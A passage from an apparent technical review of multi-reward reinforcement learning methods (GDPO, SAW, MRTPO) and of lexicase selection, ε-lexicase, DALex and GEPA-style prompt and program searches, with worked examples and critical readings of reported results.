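He and colleagues raise a related objection to GDPO. Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between rollouts are mostly noise, but GDPO scales them up to about the size of real differences. In one of their examples with four rollouts, a nearly mastered reward varies by only 0.05 either way, while only one rollout earns anything on a reward that the model is still learning. GDPO turns the 0.05 into 1.41 and the real success into 1.73. If the successful rollout scored 0.05 low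 on the nearly mastered reward, its advantage ends up lower than that of a rollout that scored 0.05 high by chance.

Stage-aware weighting (SAW) multiplies each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, measured over the whole batch. It then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. A reward that every rollout earns gets a weight of zero, and one that few rollouts earn gets a large weight. The calculation takes almost no extra compute.

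When SAW is combined with GDPO, GDPO divides a reward by its spread, and SAW multiplies it by the ratio of its spread to its mean. If the spreads in the group and the batch are similar, they cancel, and the weight is one divided by the mean. A reward that the model earns 10% of the time then counts nine times as much as one it earns 90% of the time. Adding a positive constant to a reward changes nothing in GRPO or GDPO, but it raises the mean and so lowers the weight in SAW.

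In tool calling, the reward that needed this help was format. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps with GRPO, when the model had only started to learn the format, so the neater property isn't always the easier one. SAW made the model learn the format faster. Its effect on final accuracy was smaller and varied:

| Task and model size | Method | Without SAW | With SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.6 | 33.5 |
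| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GRPO | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | GDPO | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| SQL, 3 billion | GDPO | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| SQL, 7 billion | GDPO | 71.6 | 72.2 |

The last two rows come from Zhai and colleagues, who tested SAW as a competitor to their own method. SAW made GDPO worse with the smaller SQL model.

Song and colleagues deal with the scaling problem by replacing each reward with its rank in the group, scaled to run from −1 to 1, with tied rollouts given the average of their ranks. Many of their rewards are zero for nearly every rollout, and they argue that a single exception shifts the mean and gives all the tied rollouts a negative advantage. Using ranks raised the quality of care from 0.74 to 0.77.

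Ranks keep the negative advantages, however. If one rollout in eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the usual scaling gives 2.47 to the first and −0.35 to each of the rest, while ranks give 1 and −0.14. The ratio is the same in both cases, as it must be when seven of the eight values are equal and all eight sum to zero. But ranks limit how much weight a rare result can have relative to the other rewards, so the improvement may come from reducing the extra weight that GDPO gives to rare successes.

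### Sending each reward to its own tokens

All these methods give the whole response one advantage, so a single total reward with weights chosen for each group could replace them. Separate rewards can do more if they affect different parts of the response. A format reward usually depends on a few tags, and a database query may fail because of one wrong column name.

Song and colleagues keep rewards separate for each turn in a conversation. After each of the caregiver's turns, they use fixed rules to rate the simulated patient's distress and resistance from 0 to 3. The change since the previous turn becomes a reward for that turn, which they compare with the rewards for the same turn in the other rollouts. They then add the advantage for the whole conversation. Adding this method to GDPO raised the quality-of-care score from 0.74 to 0.78. Most of the improvement was on the measure of how the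 patient's state developed, which is close to what the new rewards measure.

Zhai and colleagues go down to single tokens with Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO). It starts from GDPO's separate advantages and finds the relevant tokens for each reward in three steps:

1. It writes down the information that the reward depends on, such as the required format, the error message from the database or the correct query.
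2. It runs the model over its own finished response twice, once with all of this information in the prompt and once without the part that belongs to this reward.
3. It measures how much the model's predictions differ at each token. A large difference suggests that the token matters for this reward.

The weight of a token for a reward is then

(1 − β) + β × (difference at this token ÷ average difference in the response)

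with β = 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its overall influence on the response, but MRTPO moves that influence towards the relevant tokens.

Suppose a response has the right format, with an advantage of +1, but selects the wrong column, with an advantage of −1. GDPO adds these to zero for every token, so the model learns nothing from the response. Suppose also that the format information triples the usual difference at the tags and has no effect at the column name, and that the correct query does the opposite. The tags and the column name then each get a weight of 2 for their own reward and 0.5 for the other. The tags end up with +1.5 and the column name with −1.5, an update that no single advantage for the whole response could produce.

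MRTPO raised the average SQL score from 67.3 to 68.6 with the smaller model and from 71.6 to 73.2 with the larger one. The average instruction-following score rose from 61.4 to 62.5 and from 56.7 to 57.4. In tool calling, the final results were close to GDPO's, but the smaller model learned much faster with MRTPO. After ten steps, it produced the right format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO.

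Zhai and colleagues say that the gain grows with the number of rewards, citing improvements of 2.4 and 3.2 points on one instruction-following benchmark. Their averages don't support this, because the gains were smaller in instruction following (1.2 and 0.7 points), which has at least five rewards, than in SQL (1.3 and 1.6 points), which has three.

Two further tests on the larger SQL model help explain the gain. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the score to 71.0, slightly below GDPO, so it matters which tokens get which weights. Using one set of token weights for all the rewards gave a score of 72.6. About one point of the 1.6-point improvement therefore came from finding the important tokens, and only about 0.6 from doing so separately for each reward.

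The extra passes over the responses make a training step 10% to 20% longer. The method also needs information that changes the model's predictions at particular tokens. No such information exists for length, so the length reward, which caused the most trouble in mathematics, would still go to every token equally.

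## Selecting on one test at a time: lexicase selection

Gradient training updates a single model, so it eventually has to combine its rewards, even when each reward is assigned to its own tokens. A search that keeps a population of candidates can choose one parent for its success on one test and the next parent for its success on another. This is how *lexicase selection* works. Lee Spector proposed it in 2012 for genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by altering and recombining them.

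To choose one parent, the method takes four steps:

1. Put every candidate in a pool and shuffle the tests into a random order.
2. Take the next test and keep only the candidates in the pool with the best score on it.
3. Repeat step 2 until only one candidate, or no test, is left.
4. If several candidates remain, pick one of them at random.

Lexicase shuffles the tests again before selecting the next parent. Users normally still pick the final program by its total or average score, so lexicase only determines which candidates have offspring.

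Suppose three programs get these scores on four tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| S₁ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| S₂ | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

G is a generalist, and S₁ and S₂ are specialists. Selecting by total score always picks G. With lexicase, the first test in the shuffle decides which program is selected, because each test has a single top scorer. S₁ is selected if test 1 comes first, S₂ if test 2 or 3 does, and G if test 4 does, so their probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

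If G's score on test 4 drops to 0, its total is 11, still the highest, but lexicase never picks it. When test 4 comes first, all three programs tie, and a specialist scores highest on whichever test comes next. S₁ now wins a third of the time and S₂ two thirds.

La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ε-lexicase selection*, give a general formula. A candidate's chance of selection is

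(1 ÷ number of tests left) × the sum, over the tests on which it is best, of its chance in the pool that remains after that test

The chance is 1 if the candidate is alone in the pool, and 1 ÷ (size of the pool) if no tests are left. Without ties, it is simply the share of tests on which the candidate is best. (GEPA, a recent method for evolving prompts, uses a similar rule.)

They also prove that lexicase only picks "corners" of the Pareto front, the candidates on the front that have the best score in the population, or tie for it, on at least one test. Some corners are never picked. With its last score lowered, G still ties for the best score on test 4, so it is a corner, but lexicase never picks it because a specialist beats it on every other test. Restricting selection to corners can exclude very good candidates. If one program scores (10, 0) and another (0, 10), lexicase will never pick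 a program that scores (9, 9), though a weighted sum picks it for any weight between 0.1 and 0.9.

Lexicase also can't select the compromises that weighted sums miss. Filtering on test 1, then test 2 and so on gives the same winner as a weighted sum in which each test counts far more than the next. So every candidate that lexicase picks would also win under some set of weights. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, lexicase in effect changes the weights from parent to parent.

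### What the total does better

Choosing parents by total gives them the highest possible average total. In the first version of the example, the parents average 14 when we choose by total and 9.25 when we use lexicase. If offspring tend to resemble their parents, choosing by total also gives the better next generation.

Animal breeders faced the same choice when they wanted to improve several traits in a herd. They could work on one trait at a time, reject every animal that fell below a threshold on any trait, or rank the animals by a weighted index of all their traits. In *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection* (1942), Hazel and Lush showed that the index gains at least as much per generation as either of the other methods.

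Suppose *n* traits are independent, equally variable, equally heritable and equally important. Their sum then varies √*n* times as much as any single trait, so breeding from the top tenth by sum improves the sum √*n* times as much as breeding from the top tenth on one trait, which on average leaves the other traits unchanged. With four traits, selecting on the sum gains twice as much per generation.

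Lexicase resembles the one-trait method, except that parents in the same generation are chosen for different traits. It therefore starts at a disadvantage, and any benefit must come in later generations from the variety it preserves. If only G has offspring, the specialists' scores of 5 disappear unless mutation produces them again. Suppose instead that G and S₂ have offspring that inherit their performance on each test from one parent at random. Their total scores average 11.5, which is lower than G's. But one in sixteen of them will score (4, 5, 4, 3), for a total of 16, and the next round of selection can build on it.

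This argument assumes that each test depends on a separate part of the program. If the parts don't combine, keeping the specialists slows progress with no benefit.

### Problems where the total misleads

Variety should matter most when selecting on the total gets the search stuck at a local optimum. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021) built a problem to test this in *An Exploration of Exploration*. A candidate is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100. Scoring starts at the largest number and continues as long as no number exceeds the one before it. The numbers in this run score their own value, and all others score zero. Each position is one test, and the total is the sum over positions.

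The best list has 100 in every position. A list whose largest number is at position 61 can score on at most 40 positions. Moving the start forward usually breaks the run and lowers the total, so each starting position leads to its own local optimum. The first steps look the same on every route, and the only way to find out how far a route goes is to follow it.

Hernandez and colleagues compared lexicase with *tournament selection*, which draws a few candidates at random (here, eight) and picks the one with the highest total. Under tournament selection, each population soon converged on one starting position and got stuck. Lexicase maintained many starting positions and produced clearly better lists. Only lists that start early score anything on the early tests, so lexicase keeps choosing some of them as parents even when their totals are low.

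This experiment has known local optima and an exact split of the total, unlike the experiments with GRPO and GDPO. But the split is ideal, because every route to a peak has a test that favours it.

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, used two more natural problems. The first is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit every square exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look nothing like a complete one. Boldi and colleagues split the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each.

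The second problem is a maze in which a simulated robot scores points for getting closer to a goal, but the direct route is a dead end. The robot's progress is scored separately in each region of the maze. Suppose one robot drives straight at the goal, gains 7 metres and gets stuck. Another first moves 4 metres further away, then enters the right corridor and gains 5 metres there, for a total of 1. If the corridor is a separate region, the second robot has the best score in it, so lexicase can pick that robot as a parent.

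Over ten runs per method, splitting the score more finely gave better results on both problems. In the maze, every version with a split score reached the goal, but the version with a single score did not. Splitting the maze score by time worked about as well as splitting it by region. In the example above, the second robot makes its progress late, when the first is already stuck, so a split by time would also reveal that progress. On the knight's tour, lexicase with 16 or 64 regions also beat MAP-Elites, which explicitly preserves variety by storing the best candidate for each final position.

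However, the version with one score is a weak baseline. With a single test, lexicase always picks the current best candidate, so splitting the score also makes selection less greedy. A tournament on the total score would have helped separate the effect of less greedy selection from the effect of selecting on components.

Boldi and colleagues also tried a maze without deception, where the aim was to find robots that reach many different places using little energy. They write in the abstract that methods such as MAP-Elites generally explored better there, but in the main experiment lexicase with 64 regions did better than MAP-Elites. Splitting by time explored less well, which makes sense because variety over time need not produce variety in where the robots end up.

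### Evolving programs and formulas

In program synthesis, a search evolves a program from examples of inputs and correct outputs. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (Hernandez, Saini and Moore, 2024) reports that earlier studies found lexicase beat tournament selection on both standard collections of such problems. These problems suit lexicase because a program has to pass every test, so a good average is worth little. Many programs also tie on each test, so lexicase can filter by several tests before it picks a parent.

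In symbolic regression, a search evolves a formula to fit data, and each data point is a test. Two formulas rarely have exactly the same error, so lexicase usually picks whichever formula fits the first point best, even if it does so by luck. *ε-lexicase* avoids this by keeping every formula whose error is within ε of the best. A common choice for ε is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the errors from their own median. For errors of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 20, the median is 4 and the distances are 3, 2, 0, 5 and 16, so ε is 3 and the formulas with errors of 1, 2 and 4 stay.

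La Cava and colleagues illustrate the effect with nine formulas that all have an average error of 2.26. A tournament picks each 11% of the time. Plain lexicase picks only four, and one of those gets 40% of the selections. The version of ε-lexicase that measures ε from the best candidate still in the pool selects each formula between 5% and 20% of the time.

They then compared the methods on eight regression problems, with 50 runs each. Plain lexicase did worse than tournaments of two, but the best method on every problem was a version of ε-lexicase. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) also found that ε-lexicase did significantly better than tournaments of three on five of six problems. All six datasets were among La Cava and colleagues' eight, so this confirms the earlier result but doesn't show that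 it holds on other problems.

Tournament size also matters. In another part of the 2026 experiments, language models wrote the selection code. GPT-4o always wrote tournaments of three, GPT-4.1 mini always wrote tournaments of seven, and GPT-5 mini, with access to research papers, always wrote ε-lexicase. The table gives the median error on held-out data over 21 runs.

| Problem | Tournaments of 3 | Tournaments of 7 | ε-lexicase |
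|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 217.61 | 78.50 | 46.35 |
| Concrete | 119.57 | 94.66 | 97.90 |
| Energy, cooling | 14.65 | 11.10 | 7.02 |
| Energy, heating | 14.96 | 11.88 | 5.85 |
| Housing | 46.48 | 35.95 | 28.40 |
| Yacht | 27.34 | 7.16 | 8.71 |

A larger tournament favours high totals more strongly. Increasing the tournament size from three to seven closed at least a third of the gap to ε-lexicase on every problem, and all of it on two. So part of ε-lexicase's advantage in the main comparison probably comes from a weak baseline.

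The choice of ε also matters. When GPT-4o had access to the papers, it mostly wrote ε-lexicase selection, but usually with a fixed ε of 0.1 or less, whereas earlier work had found values of 1 or 5 best for these problems. The median error on the airfoil problem rose to 1,084.86, five times the error with its tournament selection.

### Using fewer tests in each generation

*Down-sampling* evaluates candidates on only some of the tests in each generation and uses the saved evaluations to run a longer search. *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (Boldi, Helmuth and Spector, 2022) tries it on a program-synthesis problem called Fuel Cost. The program must divide each number in a list by three, round down, subtract two and add up the results. All versions were allowed the same number of test evaluations.

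| Tests per generation | Generations | Successful runs, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| all 200 | 300 | 17 |
| 20, chosen at random | 3,000 | 40 |
| 10, chosen at random | 6,000 | 39 |

Boldi and colleagues suspected that sudden changes in the tests were hindering the search, so they also replaced the tests one at a time. This made no significant difference, with 35 to 41 successes. They suggest that many of the tests measure the same ability, so even a completely new sample favours much the same programs.

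*A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2024) is the largest comparison for regression. It used 26 problems, tournaments of five and 30 runs per method. Random down-sampling chose a tenth of the data points at random, while informed down-sampling chose points on which candidates' errors followed different patterns. For a fixed number of evaluations, ε-lexicase with random down-sampling ranked best overall, but its advantage depends heavily on the type of problem. The next table shows the number of problems on which each method had the lower median error.

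| Data points used | 13 synthetic problems | 13 real-world problems |
|---|---|---|
| all | ε-lexicase 12, tournament 1 | ε-lexicase 4, tournament 9 |
| a random tenth | ε-lexicase 13, tournament 0 | ε-lexicase 3, tournament 9, one tie |
| an informed tenth | ε-lexicase 10, tournament 3 | ε-lexicase 4, tournament 8, one tie |

Many of these differences are small, but all three rows show the same pattern. The synthetic problems also belong to a single family, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated datasets would.

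The ranking changes again when time is limited, because ε-lexicase is slow. After 24 hours, tournament selection with informed down-sampling performed as well as ε-lexicase with random down-sampling. After 15 minutes, the best method was a tournament that scored candidates on a different small batch of data points each time it selected a parent.

In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) compared lexicase selection with tournaments of seven on three synthetic formulas and four real datasets. Every method ran for 2,000 generations, so the down-sampled runs used only about a tenth as many evaluations. Without down-sampling, tournament selection was significantly worse than lexicase on two of the synthetic formulas. With down-sampling, the two performed about equally well, and tournament selection took around 40% less time. Down-sampling also made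 the populations under tournament selection much more varied. Geiger and colleagues conclude that tournament selection is the better choice for regression, but note that lexicase still seems to be ahead in program synthesis.

Selection by dominance is another possible rival. On hundreds of tests, nearly every pair of candidates would be incomparable, so researchers usually apply dominance to a few objectives such as accuracy and simplicity. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) found ε-lexicase better than a dominance-based tournament on 13 datasets and worse on 5. ε-lexicase was also better than a second method, Pareto tournament selection, on 10 datasets and worse on 2, but it took longer to train, partly because the Pareto method favours simpler formulas that are quicker to evaluate.

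### Many totals instead of one

The total score on a random tenth of the tests is a weighted sum in which most weights are zero. Down-sampling draws new weights each generation, which may be why it helps tournament selection preserve variety. DALex (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024) goes further by drawing new weights for every parent.

For each test, DALex draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero. It raises *e* to each number and divides each result by the sum of the results to get weights that add up to 1. The parent is the candidate with the lowest weighted error. If the distribution is wide, one test usually dominates. With numbers of 12, 3, −5 and −20, for example, the first test counts about 8,000 times as much as the second, and DALex behaves almost exactly like lexicase. If the width is zero, all weights are equal and DALex picks the candidate with the best ordinary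 total. At widths in between, it can pick a generalist such as the weakened G for some parents and specialists for others.

Ni and colleagues report that their method solves problems almost as well as lexicase and its variants in program synthesis, regression and deep learning. It takes much less time because it selects all the parents with one matrix multiplication, which computers do very efficiently. They conclude that using the same total score for every selection harms the search, but that adding up test scores doesn't in itself. On this view, developers have to record the components separately, but they can still add them together each time they choose a parent, as long as the weights vary enough from one choice to the next.

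### When lexicase loses its specialists

A specialist that is best on only one test can become a parent only if that test comes first in at least one selection. If a generation has *N* selections and *T* tests, the chance that a given test never comes first is (1 − 1/*T*)ᴺ. With 500 selections, this chance is 0.004% for 50 tests, 0.66% for 100 and 8.2% for 200. Over 50,000 generations, we would expect a given test to miss out about twice with 50 tests and more than 300 times with 100.

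The results on the problem with lists of numbers fit this calculation. Lexicase found nearly perfect lists with up to 50 positions, did fairly well with 100, and did much worse with 200 or more. Doubling the population to 1,000 helped in the end, even though it halved the number of generations. Small values of ε also helped. Any amount of down-sampling hurt, unlike in the Fuel Cost problem, probably because every test here measures something different, so leaving one out can eliminate a whole group of specialists.

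The best population size depends on the problem. In 2024, Hernandez and colleagues gave populations of 50 to 5,000 the same number of test evaluations. When the problem was a single smooth slope, populations of up to 500 reached the top, but those of 1,000 and 5,000 ran out of evaluations before reaching it. In another problem, each candidate could do well on only one of 100 tests. The population of 5,000 produced a specialist for every test in every run, while smaller populations produced fewer specialists.

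They then added copies of randomly chosen tests to the second problem. In lexicase, copying a test gives it more weight. In the first version of the example with G, S₁ and S₂, adding a copy of test 4 raises G's chance from 1/4 to 2/5. Specialists on tests without copies become less likely to survive. With 400 copies, the population of 5,000 ended up with fewer good specialists than the populations of 500 and 1,000. But each copy also counted as a new evaluation, which left the largest population with only 600 generations. Reusing the results for identical tests would avoid the extra evaluations but would not change the weighting.

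Having too few tests is also a problem. La Cava and colleagues point out that two tests allow at most two different score profiles among the parents. Three tests have six possible orders, so lexicase on correctness, format and brevity alone can select at most six profiles. Treating each problem the model has to solve as a separate test raises this limit.

In the worst case, choosing *N* parents with lexicase takes on the order of *T* × *N*² comparisons. Tournament selection needs about *T* × *N* operations, mostly to add up the scores. For 200 tests and 1,000 candidates, that is 200 million compared with 200,000. The difference is usually smaller in practice because the pool shrinks quickly.

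### Training neural networks

*Particularity* (2023) also describes *gradient lexicase selection*, which combines lexicase with gradient descent. The method makes several copies of a neural network and trains each on a different part of the training data. Lexicase then chooses one copy, using each training example as a test, and the next cycle starts with copies of the winner. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection* (2023) explains that the method doesn't set aside data for selection, because this would leave less for training. Augmentation (random changes to the training images) also means that no copy has trained on exactly the images used for selection.

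*Particularity* reports that the method consistently made several popular network designs more accurate on new images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, and that the networks learned more diverse internal representations.

Only one copy survives each cycle, so the method can't keep a group of specialists and combine them later, which is the usual explanation for lexicase's success. The changing order of tests may instead keep the network from fitting one average of the training examples too closely, much as down-sampling does for tournament selection. Comparing lexicase with a method that chooses the surviving copy by a randomly weighted total would help test this idea.

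## Selecting on components when language models search for prompts and programs

In genetic programming, changes to programs are mostly random, so selection provides nearly all the guidance. A language model that writes the next candidate can also read what went wrong with the last one. A system can therefore use component scores both to choose which candidate to revise and to show the model what to fix. If a system that does both works well, either use may be the reason.

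### GEPA's loop

GEPA improves the prompts of a system built on a language model and leaves the model's weights alone. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, divide the available tasks into a feedback set, whose results the rewriting model can read, and a selection set, which they use only for scoring. The search starts from one simple prompt and repeats five steps:

1. For each task in the selection set, find the prompts with the best score on it. Drop any prompt that another one dominates. Then draw a parent at random, with a probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score, alone or tied.
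2. Run the parent on a few tasks from the feedback set (three in their experiments). Save its reasoning, its answers and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or a list of documents it failed to find.
3. Give all of this to a language model, which rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it unless its average is higher than its parent's.
5. If it passes, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

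When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. (An optional merge step also combines prompts from different branches of the search.)

GEPA uses the separate task scores only when it chooses a parent. If a rewrite solves one new task in the small batch but fails one that its parent solved, the two tie and GEPA discards the rewrite. A prompt that does well on a few tasks but has a low average can help only through its descendants, because GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average. Choosing parents by their task scores requires no extra rollouts, since those scores are already needed to compute the average.

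### How far the rule favours specialists

GEPA's rule gives the same probabilities as lexicase selection when every task has a single best prompt, but the two rules treat ties differently. In the earlier example with a generalist G and specialists S₁ and S₂, lexicase never picked G after G's score on test 4 dropped to 0. GEPA counts a tie for the best score as a full lead, so G leads on one test, S₁ on two and S₂ on three, and GEPA picks G one time in six.

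Ties are very common when the only possible results are right and wrong. Every prompt that solves a task leads on it, and if no prompt solves it, they all do. Among the prompts that survive the check for dominance, the chance of becoming a parent is therefore proportional to

number of tasks the prompt solves + number of tasks no prompt solves

The second number is the same for every prompt, so the probabilities depend only on the totals. A prompt gets no extra credit for solving a task that no other prompt solves.

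Suppose ten prompts all solve the same 60 of 100 tasks, and an eleventh solves only the other 40. The ten have a combined weight of 600 and the eleventh has 40, so GEPA picks the eleventh about 6% of the time. Lexicase picks it whenever one of its tasks comes first, which happens 40% of the time. A rule that always picks the prompt with the best average never picks it. With right-or-wrong scores, GEPA's rule mainly spreads its choices over the pool, and it protects specialists much less than lexicase does. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which makes the two rules more alike.

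### The comparison on Qwen3 8B

Agrawal and colleagues argue that always revising the best prompt leaves the search stuck at a local optimum. To test this, they changed only the rule for choosing which prompts to revise. One alternative always revised the prompt with the best average score, and the other, beam search, worked from the four prompts with the best averages.

They used Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of task. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. In HoVer, the system has to find all the articles needed to check a claim. In PUPA, it answers users' requests with help from an outside model, while revealing as little personal information to it as possible. The table gives scores on held-out tasks.

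| Rule for choosing parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | 48.84 | – |
| Best average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | 53.95 | 5.11 |
| Best on some task | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | 61.28 | 12.44 |

Selecting by task did best on all four and doubled the average gain. One of the searches using the best-average rule also appears to have got stuck at a local optimum. It found a better prompt on the first attempt, then spent the rest of its budget on rewrites that did not improve it.

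The comparison doesn't show that information about individual tasks made the difference. Both alternatives are greedy, so GEPA's rule may have done better because it spreads its choices more widely. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test a rule that draws parents at random from the whole pool, or one that draws them in proportion to their averages, which is close to what GEPA's rule does when tasks are simply right or wrong. Beam search is some evidence that spreading choices isn't enough, since it spreads them over four prompts and still did no better than the best-average rule. But the four prompts with the best averages may be near-copies of each other.

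These searches were also short. GEPA used about 6,900 rollouts on HotpotQA, 3,600 on IFBench, 7,100 on HoVer and 2,400 on PUPA. Scoring one prompt on the selection set takes 300 rollouts (111 for PUPA), so the IFBench search can have scored at most 11 prompts in full, and each of the others at most 23. With so few prompts, one lucky rewrite near the start could decide the result.

Agrawal and colleagues report one score for each rule on each task, with no measure of how much scores would vary between repeated searches. GEPA's rule leads the best-average rule by 4 points on HotpotQA, which is 12 of the 300 test questions, or about one standard error for two independent samples of that size. Adding the merge step, which runs at most five times per search, lowered the IFBench score from 38.61 to 28.23 and the PUPA score from 91.85 to 86.26, although the rule for choosing parents stayed the same.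 GEPA's rule did beat the best-average rule on all four tasks, which is some evidence in its favor, because that would happen only one time in sixteen if the two rules were equally good.

In the better-known comparison between GEPA and GRPO, GEPA gained 9.6 points on average across six tasks, and GRPO gained 3.7 with 24,000 rollouts per task. This doesn't show how much the selection rule matters, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, GRPO changes the model's weights and doesn't use written feedback.

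### Later results with GEPA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tests GEPA on two newer models without changing its selection rule. On competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, neither model improved, and with Qwen the search returned the starting prompt.

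The successful mathematics search with DeepSeek didn't need selection by task. The model revised the starting prompt, then revised the result to produce the final prompt. Each prompt it revised had the highest average in the pool at the time, so the best-average rule could have chosen the same ones. The pool also kept another prompt that led on some tasks, but the search produced nothing better from it.

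In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the best candidate is the best parent. They used four methods, including GEPA, to evolve the prompts, tools and control code around GPT-5.4. For each combination of two benchmarks and two starting agents, they took the four final agents and generated three revisions of each by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not improve the most in any of the four groups.

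This weakly supports the idea behind GEPA. If every agent in a group were equally likely to improve the most, there would still be a 32% chance that the highest-scoring agent improved the most in none of the four groups. A high score also leaves less room for improvement, and part of it may be luck that doesn't carry over to the revisions. The goal of a search is to find the best revised agent, which may still come from the best parent even if a weaker one improves more.

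In these experiments, GEPA itself raised the agent's average success rate by 0.8 and 2.7 points in two settings and lowered it by 0.8 and 1.8 points in the other two, over eight evaluations of each agent. In all four settings, the evolved agent solved some tasks that the original never had and failed every attempt at others that the original had sometimes solved.

### Written feedback and sub-scores

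In the Qwen3 8B comparison, the rewriting model received the same kind of written feedback under all three rules. The best-average rule, which does not select by task, gained 6.05 points, about half of GEPA's gain. Much of GEPA's gain therefore comes from having a language model read failures and rewrite the prompt.

Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, extended GEPA's search from prompts to any text, including programs and whole agents. They measured the value of feedback by comparing searches that received it with searches that received only the total score. For a prompt that analyses facility-support requests, the feedback was a separate score for each aspect of the answer. For the other tasks, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii and writing fast programs for graphics chips, the feedback included error messages and measurements.

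| Task | Measure | With feedback | Total only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility-support prompt | test score | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Circle packing | share of the best score | 100% | 94.0% |
| Graphics programs, separate searches | at least 10% faster than the standard version | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Graphics programs, joint search | at least 10% faster than the standard version | 40% | 0% |

The sub-scores also sped up the search on the facility-support prompt. The search using them reached a validation score of 0.80 after about 100 rollouts, compared with about 600 for the search using only the total.

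None of these tests changes the rule for choosing parents. The facility-support test may not isolate the effect of feedback, because the system can both show sub-scores to the rewriting model and use them to choose parents. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the search, one for each combination of whether the rewriting model gets the sub-scores and whether the selection rule uses them.

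In another *optimize_anything* experiment, searching for programs for ten graphics problems together instead of separately raised the share of programs at least as fast as the standard version from 60% to 90%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the Pareto front, which keeps tricks discovered on one problem available for the others. But a shared pool might pass on the same tricks even if the search chose parents by average score. Sharing worsens results when the problems have little in common. When the search for a packing of 26 circles also included packings of other numbers of circles, the score for 26 circles fell from 2.6360 to 2.6313 with seven problems and to 2.5973 with eleven.

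AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, also lets the user's evaluator return several scores. Novikov and colleagues (2025) recommend this even to users who care about only one score, because they found that optimising several often improves the result on that one. They suggest that programs which excel on different measures tend to be built differently, so a language model shown these programs as examples proposes more varied ones. This is plausible, but their ablations remove other parts of the system, such as the evolutionary search and the larger language model, rather than the additional scores.

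### Searches that keep only a total, or don't select at all

Three studies from 2026 suggest that elaborate searches often do little better than simple ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other generates programs in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

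Each method had a $20 budget for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the method with rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each problem, so these counts are rough. Both simple methods beat it on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where each method generated 50 programs. Still, the method with rounds, which ignores quality when choosing parents, was competitive with a system that chooses them carefully.

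In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, the formulation of a problem affected results more than the search method did. On one problem, where lower is better, all three methods reached 0.3521 with the original formulation and 0.3482 after the researchers changed it.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, instead kept only the best program so far. In the main version, a language model writes 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. On circle packing, this reached 2.63598, the same to five decimal places as *optimize_anything* with its Pareto front. On a problem posed by Erdős, it slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result. On the same problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several top programs, adding random or deliberately different ones, and evolving separate subpopulations. In three runs per method,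 none of these did better than keeping only the best program.

Hill Sampling is less greedy than the best-average rule in the GEPA comparison, because it tries hundreds of edits before each move and can find one that escapes a local optimum. Its best packing took 14 rounds, or about 7,200 edits from a 20-billion-parameter model, while *optimize_anything* needed 63 evaluations with the much stronger GPT-5.1.

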